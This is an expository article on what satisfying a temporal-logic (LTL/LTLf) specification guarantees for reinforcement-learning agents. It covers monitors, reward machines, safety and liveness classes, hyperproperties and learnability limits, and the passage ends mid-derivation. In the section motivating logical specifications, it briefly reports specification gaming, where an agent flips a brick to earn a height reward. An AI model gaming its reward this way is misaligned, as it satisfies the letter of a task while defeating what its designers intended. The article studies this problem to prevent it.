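# What satisfying a temporal-logic task specification does and does not guarantee about agent behavior

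## Formulas, traces and the meaning of "satisfies"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets a reply" or "two processes never write to the same file at once". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, now also use it to tell agents what to do. A temporal-logic task specification is a formula about the sequence of events that a run of the agent produces. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes using such formulas to define tasks, provide reward, guide learning, and block unsafe actions through an outside controller. In each case, engineers want the agent to "satisfy its specification", a phrase that can mean at least three different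 things.

### A delivery robot

Take an office robot that must fetch a parcel and put it on a desk. Three *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are true or false at each step, are enough to describe the job: p for "the parcel is in the gripper", d for "the parcel is on the desk", and w for "the robot is on wet floor". The task is then

F d ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ G ¬w

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In English: the parcel eventually gets to the desk, it is not on the desk until the gripper has held it, and the robot is never on wet floor.

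The robot's sensors deliver pixels, wheel positions and gripper pressure, and a *labelling function* converts these readings into propositions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a map from a state, an action and the resulting state to the set of propositions true at that moment; simpler versions use only the current state. In a simulated grid, the labelling function can be a lookup table of what each square is. In a real building, it is a detector, which sometimes makes mistakes. The sequence of sets it produces over a run is the *trace*. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on the trace, so two runs with the same trace get the same verdict even if they look different to an observer.

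### Reading the formula along a trace

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, set out the standard meaning of LTL over infinite traces. "Not" and "and" work as usual, and the rest goes as follows:

- A proposition is true of a trace if it belongs to the trace's first set.
- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true of the trace that starts one step later.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at some step i, and φ is true at every step before i. After step i, neither has to stay true.
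- F φ ("eventually") is short for "true U φ": φ holds at some step.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ: there is no step at which φ fails.

This "until" is strong, because ψ must eventually hold. So ¬d U p both fixes an order and requires the robot to pick up the parcel at some point.

Delivery jobs end, so their traces can be specified in LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates every operator only up to the last step. F φ means that φ holds at the last step or earlier, G φ means that φ holds at every step up to and including the last, and X φ is false at the last step because no step follows it. Most work that specifies rewards in logic uses LTLf, according to *Do It for HER* (2026), which proposes a richer language.

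Switching from infinite to finite traces can change a formula's meaning substantially. Over an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and F G φ means that φ eventually holds permanently. Over a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean that φ holds at the last step. Under LTLf, the finite-trace interpretation, a patrol robot with the specification G F (at the checkpoint) could satisfy it by visiting the checkpoint once, at the end of its shift.

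Here are two six-step runs of the delivery robot:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | { } | { } | {p} | {p} | {d} | {d} |
| Run B | { } | { } | {p} | {p, w} | {d} | {d} |

Suppose both runs end at step 5, so that LTLf applies. In run A, F d is true because d appears at step 4. ¬d U p is true with i = 2, because p holds at step 2 and d does not appear at step 0 or 1. G ¬w is true because none of the six sets contains w. All three clauses hold, so run A satisfies the formula. Run B also satisfies F d and ¬d U p, but w appears at step 3, so G ¬w and the whole formula are false, even though the other five steps are dry. A run would also violate the formula if a colleague left the parcel on the desk before the robot had touched it, because d would come before p and nothing the robot did afterwards could make ¬d U p true.

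Now suppose that step 5 is only where the observer stopped watching. Amjad and colleagues insist on this distinction: the beginning of a long run is not a short run. For beginnings they use a three-valued reading of LTL. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. Run B is false whatever follows. Run A, which was plainly true a moment ago, is undecided, because the robot could still roll into a puddle at step 6. The labels are identical in both readings, so anyone who reports that a run satisfied its formula needs to say whether the run had ended. (G ¬w is a *safety* property, whose every violation shows up at some finite point, while F d is a *liveness* property, which any finite beginning can still go on to fulfil.)

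### One word, three claims

A robot does not produce the same trace every time. The usual model of its surroundings is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where runs start, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Together, the policy and the MDP determine a probability distribution over runs, and the labelling function turns each run into a trace.

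Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, treat a formula φ as a function that gives 1 for a run that satisfies it and 0 for a run that does not. The *satisfaction probability* of a policy π is the average of that function over the policy's runs:

J(π) = E[⟦φ⟧(ρ)], with the run ρ drawn from the runs that π generates.

"Satisfies" can therefore describe a single observed trace, a policy or a whole model. A trace either makes the formula true or does not, while a policy makes it true with some probability q in a particular MDP. Model checking, the automated verification of hardware and software, applies the term to a whole model. In the RWTH Aachen lecture *Linear temporal logic*, a system satisfies φ only if every trace it can produce makes φ true.

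Suppose the robot's usual route passes a leaking water cooler, and in one run out of ten its wheels slide onto the wet patch. The deliveries otherwise go perfectly. A log of one good run satisfies the formula φ, and the policy satisfies φ with probability 0.9. The model of the robot in its building does not satisfy φ, because some of its possible runs violate it. The model does not satisfy ¬φ either, because it also has good runs, whereas a single trace always satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ.

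A policy can satisfy a specification with probability 1 even if some possible runs violate it. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a small MDP in which the task is to reach a state s1. One action from the start leads to either s1 or a dead end with equal probability, so the policy that takes it scores 0.5. The other action leads to a waiting state, from which each further step reaches s1 with a small probability ε. The chance of still waiting after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero, so this policy scores 1 and is optimal. The run that waits forever has probability zero but is still a path through the model, so a check that covers every path regardless of probability would reject the policy. Similarly, a gripper that misses half the time and retries until it succeeds will succeed with probability 1, although a run in which it always misses is possible. Probability 1 is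 enough for most purposes, but it is a weaker guarantee than satisfaction on every run, and both guarantees hold only for the model as written.

### From formula to monitor to reward

To check a formula while the robot is running, an engineer needs a *monitor*, a program that follows the trace step by step and reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated or undecided. An engineer can build one by hand using *formula progression*, which rewrites the formula after each step into what must still be true of the rest of the trace. The rewriting is short for the delivery task.

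- F d becomes "true" once d appears and otherwise stays as it is.
- ¬d U p becomes "true" once p appears, becomes "false" if d appears without p, and otherwise stays. (*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) treats the general pattern in the same way.)
- G ¬w becomes "false" if w appears and otherwise stays.

Combining the clauses gives a monitor with four states. The label w leads from every state to "violated", so the table omits w.

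| State | What remains to be shown | Moves when w is absent |
|---|---|---|
| m0 (start) | F d ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ G ¬w | p without d: to m1; p with d: to m2; d without p: to "violated"; neither: stay |
| m1 | F d ∧ G ¬w | d: to m2; otherwise stay |
| m2 | G ¬w | stay |
| violated | false | stay |

Run A takes the monitor through m0, m0, m1, m1, m2, m2. Run B moves it to "violated" at step 3, where it stays. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes that a definite verdict never changes for any LTL formula. In the other three states, the verdict over an infinite trace is "undecided", so this monitor can never report success and, at best, reports no violation.

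The LTLf reading fixes that by making m2 an accepting state. A run satisfies the formula if it ends in m2, but not if it ends in m0 or m1. The table is then a deterministic finite automaton. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) states that every LTLf formula has such an automaton, which accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy the formula.

Larger formulas are harder to handle. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives the correct three-valued verdicts, but only with a simplifier that recognises every formula that has become trivially true or false. They also warn that repeated rewriting can make a formula grow exponentially. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues write in *LTL and Beyond* that the automaton can be even larger, with a size doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but that the available tools work well in practice.

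A *reward machine* is the same kind of device with numbers attached. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, a rule for moving between states according to the labels, and a rule for the reward paid along the way. Their own example is close to the parcel: an agent in an office grid earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office, and the episode ends with nothing if it steps on a decoration. For the delivery robot the machine looks like this:

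| State | Labels at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no pickup yet) | none of p, d, w | u0 | 0 |
| u0 | p, without d or w | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | p and d, without w | delivered (end) | 1 |
| u0 | w, or d without p | failed (end) | 0 |
| u1 (picked up) | neither d nor w | u1 | 0 |
| u1 | d, without w | delivered (end) | 1 |
| u1 | w | failed (end) | 0 |

The machine differs from the monitor mainly in that delivery ends the episode. Camacho and colleagues describe a general method for turning an automaton into a reward machine, which gives the reward at every step that lands in an accepting state. Applied directly to m2, this method would give the robot a reward of 1 for each step it stayed on dry floor after the delivery. Their coffee example prevents this with an extra clause that allows an agent with the coffee to be in the office only at the final step. Ending the episode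 has much the same effect here, but G ¬w then covers only the steps up to delivery, so a robot that drives through the puddle on its way home loses no reward.

The policy also has to take the machine's state into account. Suppose the environment state records only the robot's position. In the corridor outside the mailroom, the robot should go in if the parcel is still there and move away from the mailroom if it has already collected the parcel. A rule that chooses actions from position alone can't do both. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore let the policy choose its action from the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. The pairs form an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can run on it. According to *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most standard approaches still convert the formula into a finite automaton and use it to guide learning.

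### Why state tasks in logic at all

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies a specification as written without achieving what its author intended. In one case, an agent was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red brick's underside. It flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it.

Hand-written rewards invite this sort of problem because it is hard to express what one wants as a reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the choices facing the designer of a warehouse robot: when to give a reward, how large the collision penalty should be relative to the reward for a successful move, and how finely to reward progress. In their view, the underlying problem is that a reward function has to both state the task and guide the learning. A formula such as F g ∧ G ¬o, "reach the goal and never hit an obstacle", only states the task,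 and a person can read it.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two routes and wants to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. The careless route always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. The careful route avoids bad states and reaches the goal, except that with probability p the agent slips and stays in a bad state for ever. The careful route is better, since it succeeds with probability 1 − p and the careless one never does.

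We can try to express the same preference with rewards, using +1 for the goal, a penalty r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8 per step. The total penalty is r for one bad step and r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r for an endless stay, which the careful agent risks with probability p. If p is 0.1, the careful route's expected penalty is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 produces the wanted behaviour. If p is 0.3, its expected penalty is 1.5r, more than the careless route's certain penalty of r. Raising r then widens the gap, and no value of r works. The formula ¬b U g, "no bad state until the goal", ranks the routes correctly at either value of p.

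The example shows a problem only for rewards that depend on the current state alone and so penalize every bad step. Littman and colleagues explain that a little memory, enough to penalize the first bad step and ignore the rest, fixes this. A reward machine supplies that memory. Logic also has limits: *Do It for HER* objects that LTLf can use only true-or-false propositions, which restricts the tasks it can express. The better argument for logic is that the designer writes down the requirement and leaves the numbers to a construction that someone has proved correct. This helps only with requirements the designer has thought of, since a formula such as ¬b U g constrains only b and g.

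## What a verdict establishes for safety, liveness and ordering

Which verdicts a monitor can reach depends on the type of requirement. The delivery robot's monitor can report a violation but never a success. If the task were only to get the parcel to the desk, it could report a success but never a violation. Leslie Lamport drew the basic division in 1977, between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

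### Bad prefixes and good continuations

A *trace property* is the set of infinite traces that a requirement allows, and every LTL formula defines one. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) adopted Lamport's formal definition of safety with a small change and added the first formal definition of liveness. Let u be a finite sequence of label sets, v an infinite one, and uv the trace consisting of u followed by v.

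- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P begins with some finite u such that uv is outside P for every v. Such a u is a *bad prefix*.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite u has some v such that uv is in P.

For G ¬w, any prefix that contains w is bad. F d has no bad prefixes, because d can always appear later. The bad thing in a safety property happens at an identifiable step, but Alpern and Schneider point out that the good thing in a liveness property need not happen at one. For example, no single step fulfils the liveness property "the robot returns to its charger infinitely often".

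Here "can" means only that d comes later in some sequence of labels. Such sequences exist even when the robot has a dead battery and will not deliver anything.

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider prove, however, that every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but an elementary argument also works. Take any property P, and let S be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P. S contains P. It is also a safety property, because any trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that prefix is outside S too.

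Now let L consist of the traces in P and all traces outside S. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite u has a continuation in L. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every trace that begins with u is outside S and therefore in L. Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem in a different way and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

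### Splitting the delivery task

The robot's formula was F d ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ G ¬w. Its first clause is a liveness property and its last a safety property, while the ordering clause in the middle is a mixture. To separate the mixture we need *weak until*, written W, which drops the demand that the awaited event ever happens:

¬d W p = (¬d U p) ∨ G ¬d

In words, the parcel is not on the desk until the gripper has held it, and if the gripper never holds it, the parcel is never on the desk. This is a pure ordering rule and a safety property, whose bad prefixes are those in which d appears before p has appeared. The ordinary until adds a liveness part:

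¬d U p = (¬d W p) ∧ F p

Alpern and Schneider split "until" in the same way. The safety part of the whole task is then (¬d W p) ∧ G ¬w, and the liveness part is F d ∧ F p. F p is redundant, because if a run satisfies the weak ordering and the agent gets the parcel to the desk, the agent must have picked it up. The designer could therefore have written W instead of "until" without changing the formula's meaning.

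The choice matters if the specification omits F d. If it contains only ¬d W p and G ¬w, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies it. Manna and Pnueli (1990) describe the classic programming case in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*. A specification forbids two processes from being in their critical sections (the parts of the code that use a shared resource) at the same time, but omits the requirement that a waiting process eventually gets in. A program that lets no process in satisfies this specification. They recommend using the types of property as a checklist and asking, for each type, whether a relevant requirement is missing.

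### What a finite observation can establish

A safety violation is permanent, so once the robot has been on wet floor, nothing it does later can make G ¬w true. A thousand dry steps show only that no violation has happened so far, and the robot could still reach wet floor on the next step. Concluding more from the log requires a further argument that the future will resemble the past.

The monitor can confirm F d at the first step where d holds, but it can never refute it. A robot that has stood idle for a week has not violated "the parcel eventually gets to the desk". Properties that some finite prefix always confirms when they are true are called *guarantee* or *co-safety* properties. F d is both a co-safety property and a liveness property.

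Other liveness properties can't even be confirmed. One of the most common requirements for a system that serves people is G (r → F a), "every request eventually gets an answer". Amjad and colleagues show that no finite observation can settle it. After any observation, requests could keep arriving and never get an answer, which would violate the formula, or answers could follow at every step, which would satisfy it, so the monitor outputs "undecided" forever.

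Monitors for the two versions of the ordering clause, ¬d W p and ¬d U p, give the same report at every step. The formulas differ only on the infinite run in which the robot never touches the parcel and the parcel never reaches the desk, and no finite observation is enough to identify that run. Monitoring alone therefore cannot check the stronger guarantee that U seems to offer.

Checking clause by clause can also miss violations. Alpern and Schneider prove that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is the conjunction of two *liveness* properties. G ¬w, for instance, is equivalent to

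(G ¬w ∨ F G p) ∧ (G ¬w ∨ F G ¬p)

because the gripper cannot end up both permanently holding the parcel and permanently without it. One wet step makes the whole formula false for good. But a monitor that looks at only one half would stay at "undecided" for ever, since the gripper could still settle into the required state later. Nobody would write the wet-floor rule like this. Still, it is a reason to monitor the full conjunction as well as its clauses.

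Whether a monitor can still reach a verdict can depend on what has already happened. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a formula *monitorable* if, after every prefix, some finite continuation would produce a definite verdict. The delivery task is monitorable, since one wet step is always enough for the verdict "violated". Bollig's counterexample is X p ∨ G F p, "p holds at the next step, or p holds infinitely often". If p holds at the next step, the monitor can report success and stop. Otherwise it will never reach a verdict. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), most liveness properties in the literature are not monitorable in the intuitive sense, and no simple test on a formula's form decides whether it is monitorable.

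We can get more verdicts if we accept weaker guarantees from them. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes a trade-off between the guarantees that monitors give and the properties they can handle. At one extreme, if a monitor only has to avoid contradicting the specification, every property has one, because a monitor that always outputs "undecided" qualifies. Amjad and colleagues discuss another option, an LTL variant called RV-LTL. Where the three-valued reading gives "undecided", RV-LTL gives the verdict that the run would get if it ended now, and marks it as provisional. For G (r → F a), it would report "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" after the answer. This helps an operator watching a screen, but a provisional verdict proves nothing about the run as a whole, because it can flip at any later step.

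Everything above assumes that any sequence of labels could come next, but a monitor can also be given a model of the system that rules some sequences out. Bollig gives the example of a system that produces p for a while, then exactly one of r ("recovered") or e ("error"), and then p forever. Without the model, a monitor could never confirm the requirement that no error ever happens. With it, the monitor can confirm this as soon as r appears. Similarly, a monitor whose model specifies that a robot with a dead battery stays where it is could report F d as violated. These verdicts hold only if the model is right.

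Engineers normally have to reason about a model of the system, instead of watching it, to establish "always" or "infinitely often". Alpern and Schneider explain that safety and liveness need different proofs. For G ¬w, the engineer shows that the robot starts on dry floor and that no action it may take leads from dry floor to wet floor. For F d, the engineer defines a measure of how far the robot is from finishing, such as the number of moves left, and shows that it keeps shrinking until the parcel arrives.

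### Deadlines and the end of an episode

A deadline makes "eventually" refutable. The formula F≤60 d means "d holds now or within the next 60 steps" and abbreviates the disjunction of d, X d, X X d and so on, up to 60 X's. A monitor can decide it by step 60 at the latest. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call a formula *finitary* if there is a fixed number of steps after which the verdict is certain, whatever the trace. They note that such formulas are clumsy to write in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

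Adding a time limit has a larger effect on the request formula. G (r → F≤60 a), "every request gets an answer within 60 steps", is a safety property, because any violation is visible 60 steps after the unanswered request. A monitor will therefore detect every violation, whereas it could never reach a verdict on the version without a time limit. It still cannot report success, since another request may always come.

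The 60-step limit is now part of the requirement, though. A robot that waits out a fire drill and answers at step 61 has failed permanently, while one that always answers at step 60 passes. If the designer only meant "reasonably soon", the formula is too strict in the first case and too lax in the second. Leaving out the limit doesn't capture that intention either, because F a accepts an answer after ten years.

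LTLf interprets the same formulas over finite traces, so each one is either true or false when the episode ends. A finished episode can therefore refute F d and confirm G ¬w. It can also give the two ordering clauses different truth values. If the episode ends with the parcel untouched and the desk still empty, ¬d W p is true and ¬d U p is false.

Evaluating a formula over a finite episode has side effects at the episode's end. If a request arrives on the last step, G (r → F a) is false unless the answer comes in the same step, even if no robot could have answered that quickly. If the robot decides when its shift ends, it can avoid a violation by ending the shift before the next request arrives. The verdict also covers nothing that happens after the episode. A robot rolling at full speed towards a puddle when the episode stops satisfies G ¬w, just as a safely parked one does.

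The length of the episode can change which policy is best. In the small MDP from Jothimurugan and colleagues, the waiting policy succeeds with probability 1 if it has unlimited time, while the gamble succeeds with probability 0.5. If each waiting step reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and the episode allows only 50 steps, the waiting policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39, and the gamble is the better choice. Someone who trains with a time limit and reports the result as satisfaction of "eventually" has instead optimised for reaching the goal within that limit.

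### The Manna–Pnueli classes

Manna and Pnueli sort properties into finer classes than safety and liveness. They start from a set of good finite traces, for example those that end with the robot at a checkpoint c, and classify each property by which of a run's prefixes must be good: all of them, at least one, infinitely many, or all from some step on. The table adds the finitary class and the two classes of logical combinations, as in the list by Yang and colleagues. The last column gives the definite verdicts that a monitor without information about the system can reach for the example formula over infinite traces.

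| Class | Which prefixes must be good | Example | Possible definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | fixed number of steps decides | F≤60 d | satisfied, violated |
| Safety | all | G ¬w | violated |
| Guarantee | at least one | F d | satisfied |
| Obligation | combination of safety and guarantee | F d ∧ G ¬w | violated |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | G F c | none |
| Persistence | all from some step on | F G c | none |
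| Reactivity | combination of recurrence and persistence | G F c ∧ F G ¬w | none |

The classes overlap. A finitary property is both a safety and a guarantee property, and recurrence and persistence each include every property in the first four rows. The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa. For example, "not always dry" means "eventually wet". Manna and Pnueli prove that recurrence and persistence are related in the same way.

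Other formulas in a class can allow different verdicts from the example. F d ∨ G ¬w is an obligation property too, but a monitor can only ever report it as satisfied, because after a wet step the delivery may still come. The class is therefore a guide to what a monitor can do and doesn't replace an analysis of the formula. (It also limits what a learning algorithm can promise about the policy it produces.)

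Most requirements that people write in practice are monitorable. The documentation of Spot, a tool for working with LTL formulas, classifies 55 common specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. It lists 37 as safety, 2 as obligation, 1 as guarantee, and the other 15 as recurrence, persistence or reactivity. Amjad and colleagues prove that all obligation properties, which include safety and guarantee properties, are monitorable, so at least 40 of the 55 patterns are. Of those 40, 37 are safety properties, for which a monitor can detect violations but usually cannot confirm that the property holds.

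### Requirements about more than one run

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. In the notation of Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), a system satisfies a formula if T ⊆ P, where T is the set of traces the system can produce and P is the set the formula allows. Removing traces from T cannot make the system violate the formula, so LTL cannot express any requirement that a system can break merely by having fewer possible traces.

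No LTL formula can express the requirement that a reset always remains possible. Suppose two robots have reset buttons, but one button works and the other has had its wire cut. If nobody presses the working button, the two robots can produce identical traces, with no reset at any step. The robot with the working button would satisfy any formula that expressed the requirement, so the formula would be true of all that robot's traces, including the one without a reset. But that is the only trace the other robot can produce, so it would also satisfy the formula, although it cannot be reset. F reset and G F reset are not substitutes, because they require resets to actually happen.

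The requirement needs a *branching-time* logic, which describes the tree of possible futures instead of a single line. In computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson proposed in 1981, the requirement is written AG EF reset. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here", so the formula requires that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a reset. However, LTL can express some properties that CTL cannot, such as F G p. CTL* can express everything that either logic can.

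"Secret inputs do not affect visible outputs" fails for a related reason. Let s mean "the parcel is confidential", which only the sender should know, and let v mean "the light on the robot is on", which everyone in the corridor can see. To keep the example small, suppose that both stay the same throughout a run. There are three robots:

| Robot | Labels at every step if the parcel is confidential | Labels at every step if it is not |
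|---|---|---|
| Light always on | {s, v} | {v} |
| Light always off | {s} | { } |
| Light on only for confidential parcels | {s, v} | { } |

The first two robots keep the secret. If an LTL formula φ expressed the requirement, both would satisfy it, so all four of their traces would make φ true. The third robot can produce only two traces, {s, v} repeated forever and { } repeated forever, and both are among those four. It would therefore satisfy φ too, even though anyone in the corridor can learn the secret from its light, so no such φ exists. Each of the third robot's traces is acceptable on its own, and the leak appears only when someone compares the two.

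Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on the whole set of traces *hyperproperties*. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is one of the members. Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014) and their co-authors extended LTL to HyperLTL, which can refer to several traces at once. For the robot's light, the formula would be ∀π ∀π′ G (v_π ↔ v_π′), which means that on any two runs π and π′, the light is on at the same steps. Some security rules can be checked one trace at a time. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is an ordinary trace property, as Clarkson and Schneider note, and so is access control. Outside security, reachable resets and comparisons between runs matter for side effects, which some definitions describe in terms of lost options or a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

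This affects what an engineer can check before training, because a deterministic policy only narrows down the runs that an environment allows. If every possible run in the building keeps the robot off wet floor, every policy does too. Secrecy doesn't carry over this way. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that freely chooses between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A version that always prints the secret bit only removes options, but it breaks the rule. Training could lead an agent to such a version without the agent doing anything that the original system ruled out.

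A requirement on an average over all runs also applies to the system as a whole. Suppose a robot responds to a request in half a second in nine runs out of ten and takes three seconds in the tenth. The mean over all runs is 0.75 seconds, so the robot meets "the mean response time over all runs is below one second". It fails "the mean response time in each run is below one second" because of the slow run. Clarkson and Schneider classify the requirement on each run as a trace property and the requirement on the overall mean as a hyperproperty. A required satisfaction probability, such as "the policy delivers the parcel in at least 90% of runs", is also a hyperproperty.

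## What training on a formula guarantees about the learned policy

An engineer who trains a robot on a formula wants the policy most likely to satisfy it. Reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise sums of rewards, so the engineer must first turn the formula into rewards. Alur, Bansal and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The engineer translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment's MDP, attaches rewards to the combination, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The first two steps are exact, but the last two normally involve approximations.

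### Automaton and product

An LTLf formula translates into a finite automaton like the delivery monitor, whose accepting state is m2. Infinite traces have no last step, so they need a different acceptance rule. A *Büchi automaton* accepts a trace if some path through its states that follows the trace's labels visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can express every LTL formula and make nondeterministic choices only in their initial part.

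The formula F G c means "the robot eventually stays at the checkpoint for good". Its automaton starts in a waiting state and can stay there whatever the labels are. At any time it may jump to an accepting state. After that, a single step without c sends it to a trap state. The trace so far doesn't determine when to jump, so the policy makes that choice through an extra action that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot.

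Pairing the automaton's state with the environment's, as with reward machines, gives the *product* MDP. An algorithm can simulate it without knowing any transition probabilities, by taking a step in the environment and moving the automaton according to the labels. Shao proves that the highest probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often in the product equals the highest satisfaction probability in the original environment. For an individual policy, the probability in the product can be lower than the satisfaction probability in the environment, but never higher. For example, if a policy jumps too early and the robot then leaves the checkpoint, the automaton can no longer accept, even if the robot later returns for good and its trace satisfies F G c.

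### Turning acceptance into reward

Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its value, for a discount factor γ below 1. Discounting can change which policy is best. In the small MDP from Jothimurugan and colleagues, the gamble reaches s1 with probability 0.5, and the waiting policy reaches it with probability 1 but may take a long time. If arrival at s1 earns a reward of 1, the two policies have these values:

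| Chance of arriving per waiting step | γ | Value of gamble | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.089 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.091 |

Raising γ corrects the ranking in the second row, but a slower waiting state reverses it again. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine with a discount factor below 1 avoids the problem. They give an environment in which, whatever rewards and discount factor the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make the highest-scoring policy differ from the one most likely to reach the goal. The proof covers rewards that depend on the whole history, and it adapts to safety formulas. (Discounting also favours shorter routes among equally reliable ones.)

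Long-run average reward works better for simple formulas. If the robot earns 1 on every step after the parcel has reached the desk, its average reward tends to 1 in a successful run and stays at 0 in any other, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying F d. A similar reward machine works for safety formulas. But for G F c, "visit the checkpoint infinitely often", Alur and colleagues show that no single machine that reads only the labels works in every environment. For any such machine, there is an environment where frequent but unreliable visits score higher than rare but certain ones.

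Another approach changes the discount at accepting states. In the simplest version of Shao's scheme, each visit to an accepting state earns a reward R and multiplies everything afterwards by 1 − R, while other steps are not discounted at all. A run with k such visits earns

R + (1 − R)R + … + (1 − R)ᵏ⁻¹R = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

and a run with infinitely many earns 1. The expected reward therefore approaches the satisfaction probability as R shrinks, but a run that violates the formula after many visits can still earn a lot.

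Suppose a patrol robot with the task G F c has two routes. On the first, a door is permanently locked in 20% of runs, so the satisfaction probability is 0.8. On the second, the robot has a 0.2% chance of falling down the stairs after each visit to the checkpoint, and it can't get back up. It will eventually fall, so the satisfaction probability is 0. With R = 0.01, the first route has a value of 0.8 and the second about 0.83, so the learner picks a policy that almost surely violates the formula. With R = 0.001, the second route's value drops to about 0.33, and the first route correctly ranks higher.

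For any finite environment, some value of R is small enough, but how small depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Alur and colleagues make this point about the whole family of methods, and note that practitioners choose an extreme default value. Shao derives bounds that help in choosing R, and adds a counter of accepting visits so that early visits, which may not lead to satisfying the formula, can earn less reward than later ones. These results assume finitely many states and actions, and Shao describes guarantees for continuous environments as an open problem.

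Rewards for acceptance can be rare, so designers often add *reward shaping*, which rewards progress. The standard form gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, note that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the added terms cancel along a run and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. If Φ is 0.5 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise, picking the parcel up and putting it down again brings no net gain. A plain bonus for each pickup would reward the robot for doing this forever. Since potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, it doesn't correct mistakes in the original reward.

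Some algorithms for learning from discounted rewards have guarantees after a finite number of samples, but a policy with nearly optimal reward may not have a nearly optimal probability of satisfying the formula. A floor that never floods and one that floods with probability 0.000001 per step look almost the same over a thousand steps, and they earn almost the same reward under any discounted reward. Over an infinite run, however, the first floor satisfies G ¬w (the floor never floods) with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. Alur and colleagues use this sensitivity to prove that no step-by-step conversion of safety formulas into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with nearly optimal reward also has a nearly optimal probability of satisfying the formula.

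### Why finite data are not enough

The usual standard for a learning algorithm designed directly for formulas is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In every environment, the algorithm must then return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses must be bounded by a polynomial that depends only on 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

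Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. F d and G ¬w are not finitary, so no such algorithm exists for either. The result holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

The argument uses two environments that look the same for a long time. In each, a robot stands in a lobby with two buttons, and its task is to reach the office eventually. One button opens the office and the other sends the robot to a storeroom with no exit. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The left button opens the office in the first environment, and the right one does in the second. The best policy in either environment is to keep pressing the correct button, which succeeds with probability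 1. A robot that only presses the wrong button never reaches the office.

Until a press works, the data from the two buildings are identical. The chance that at least one of N presses works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

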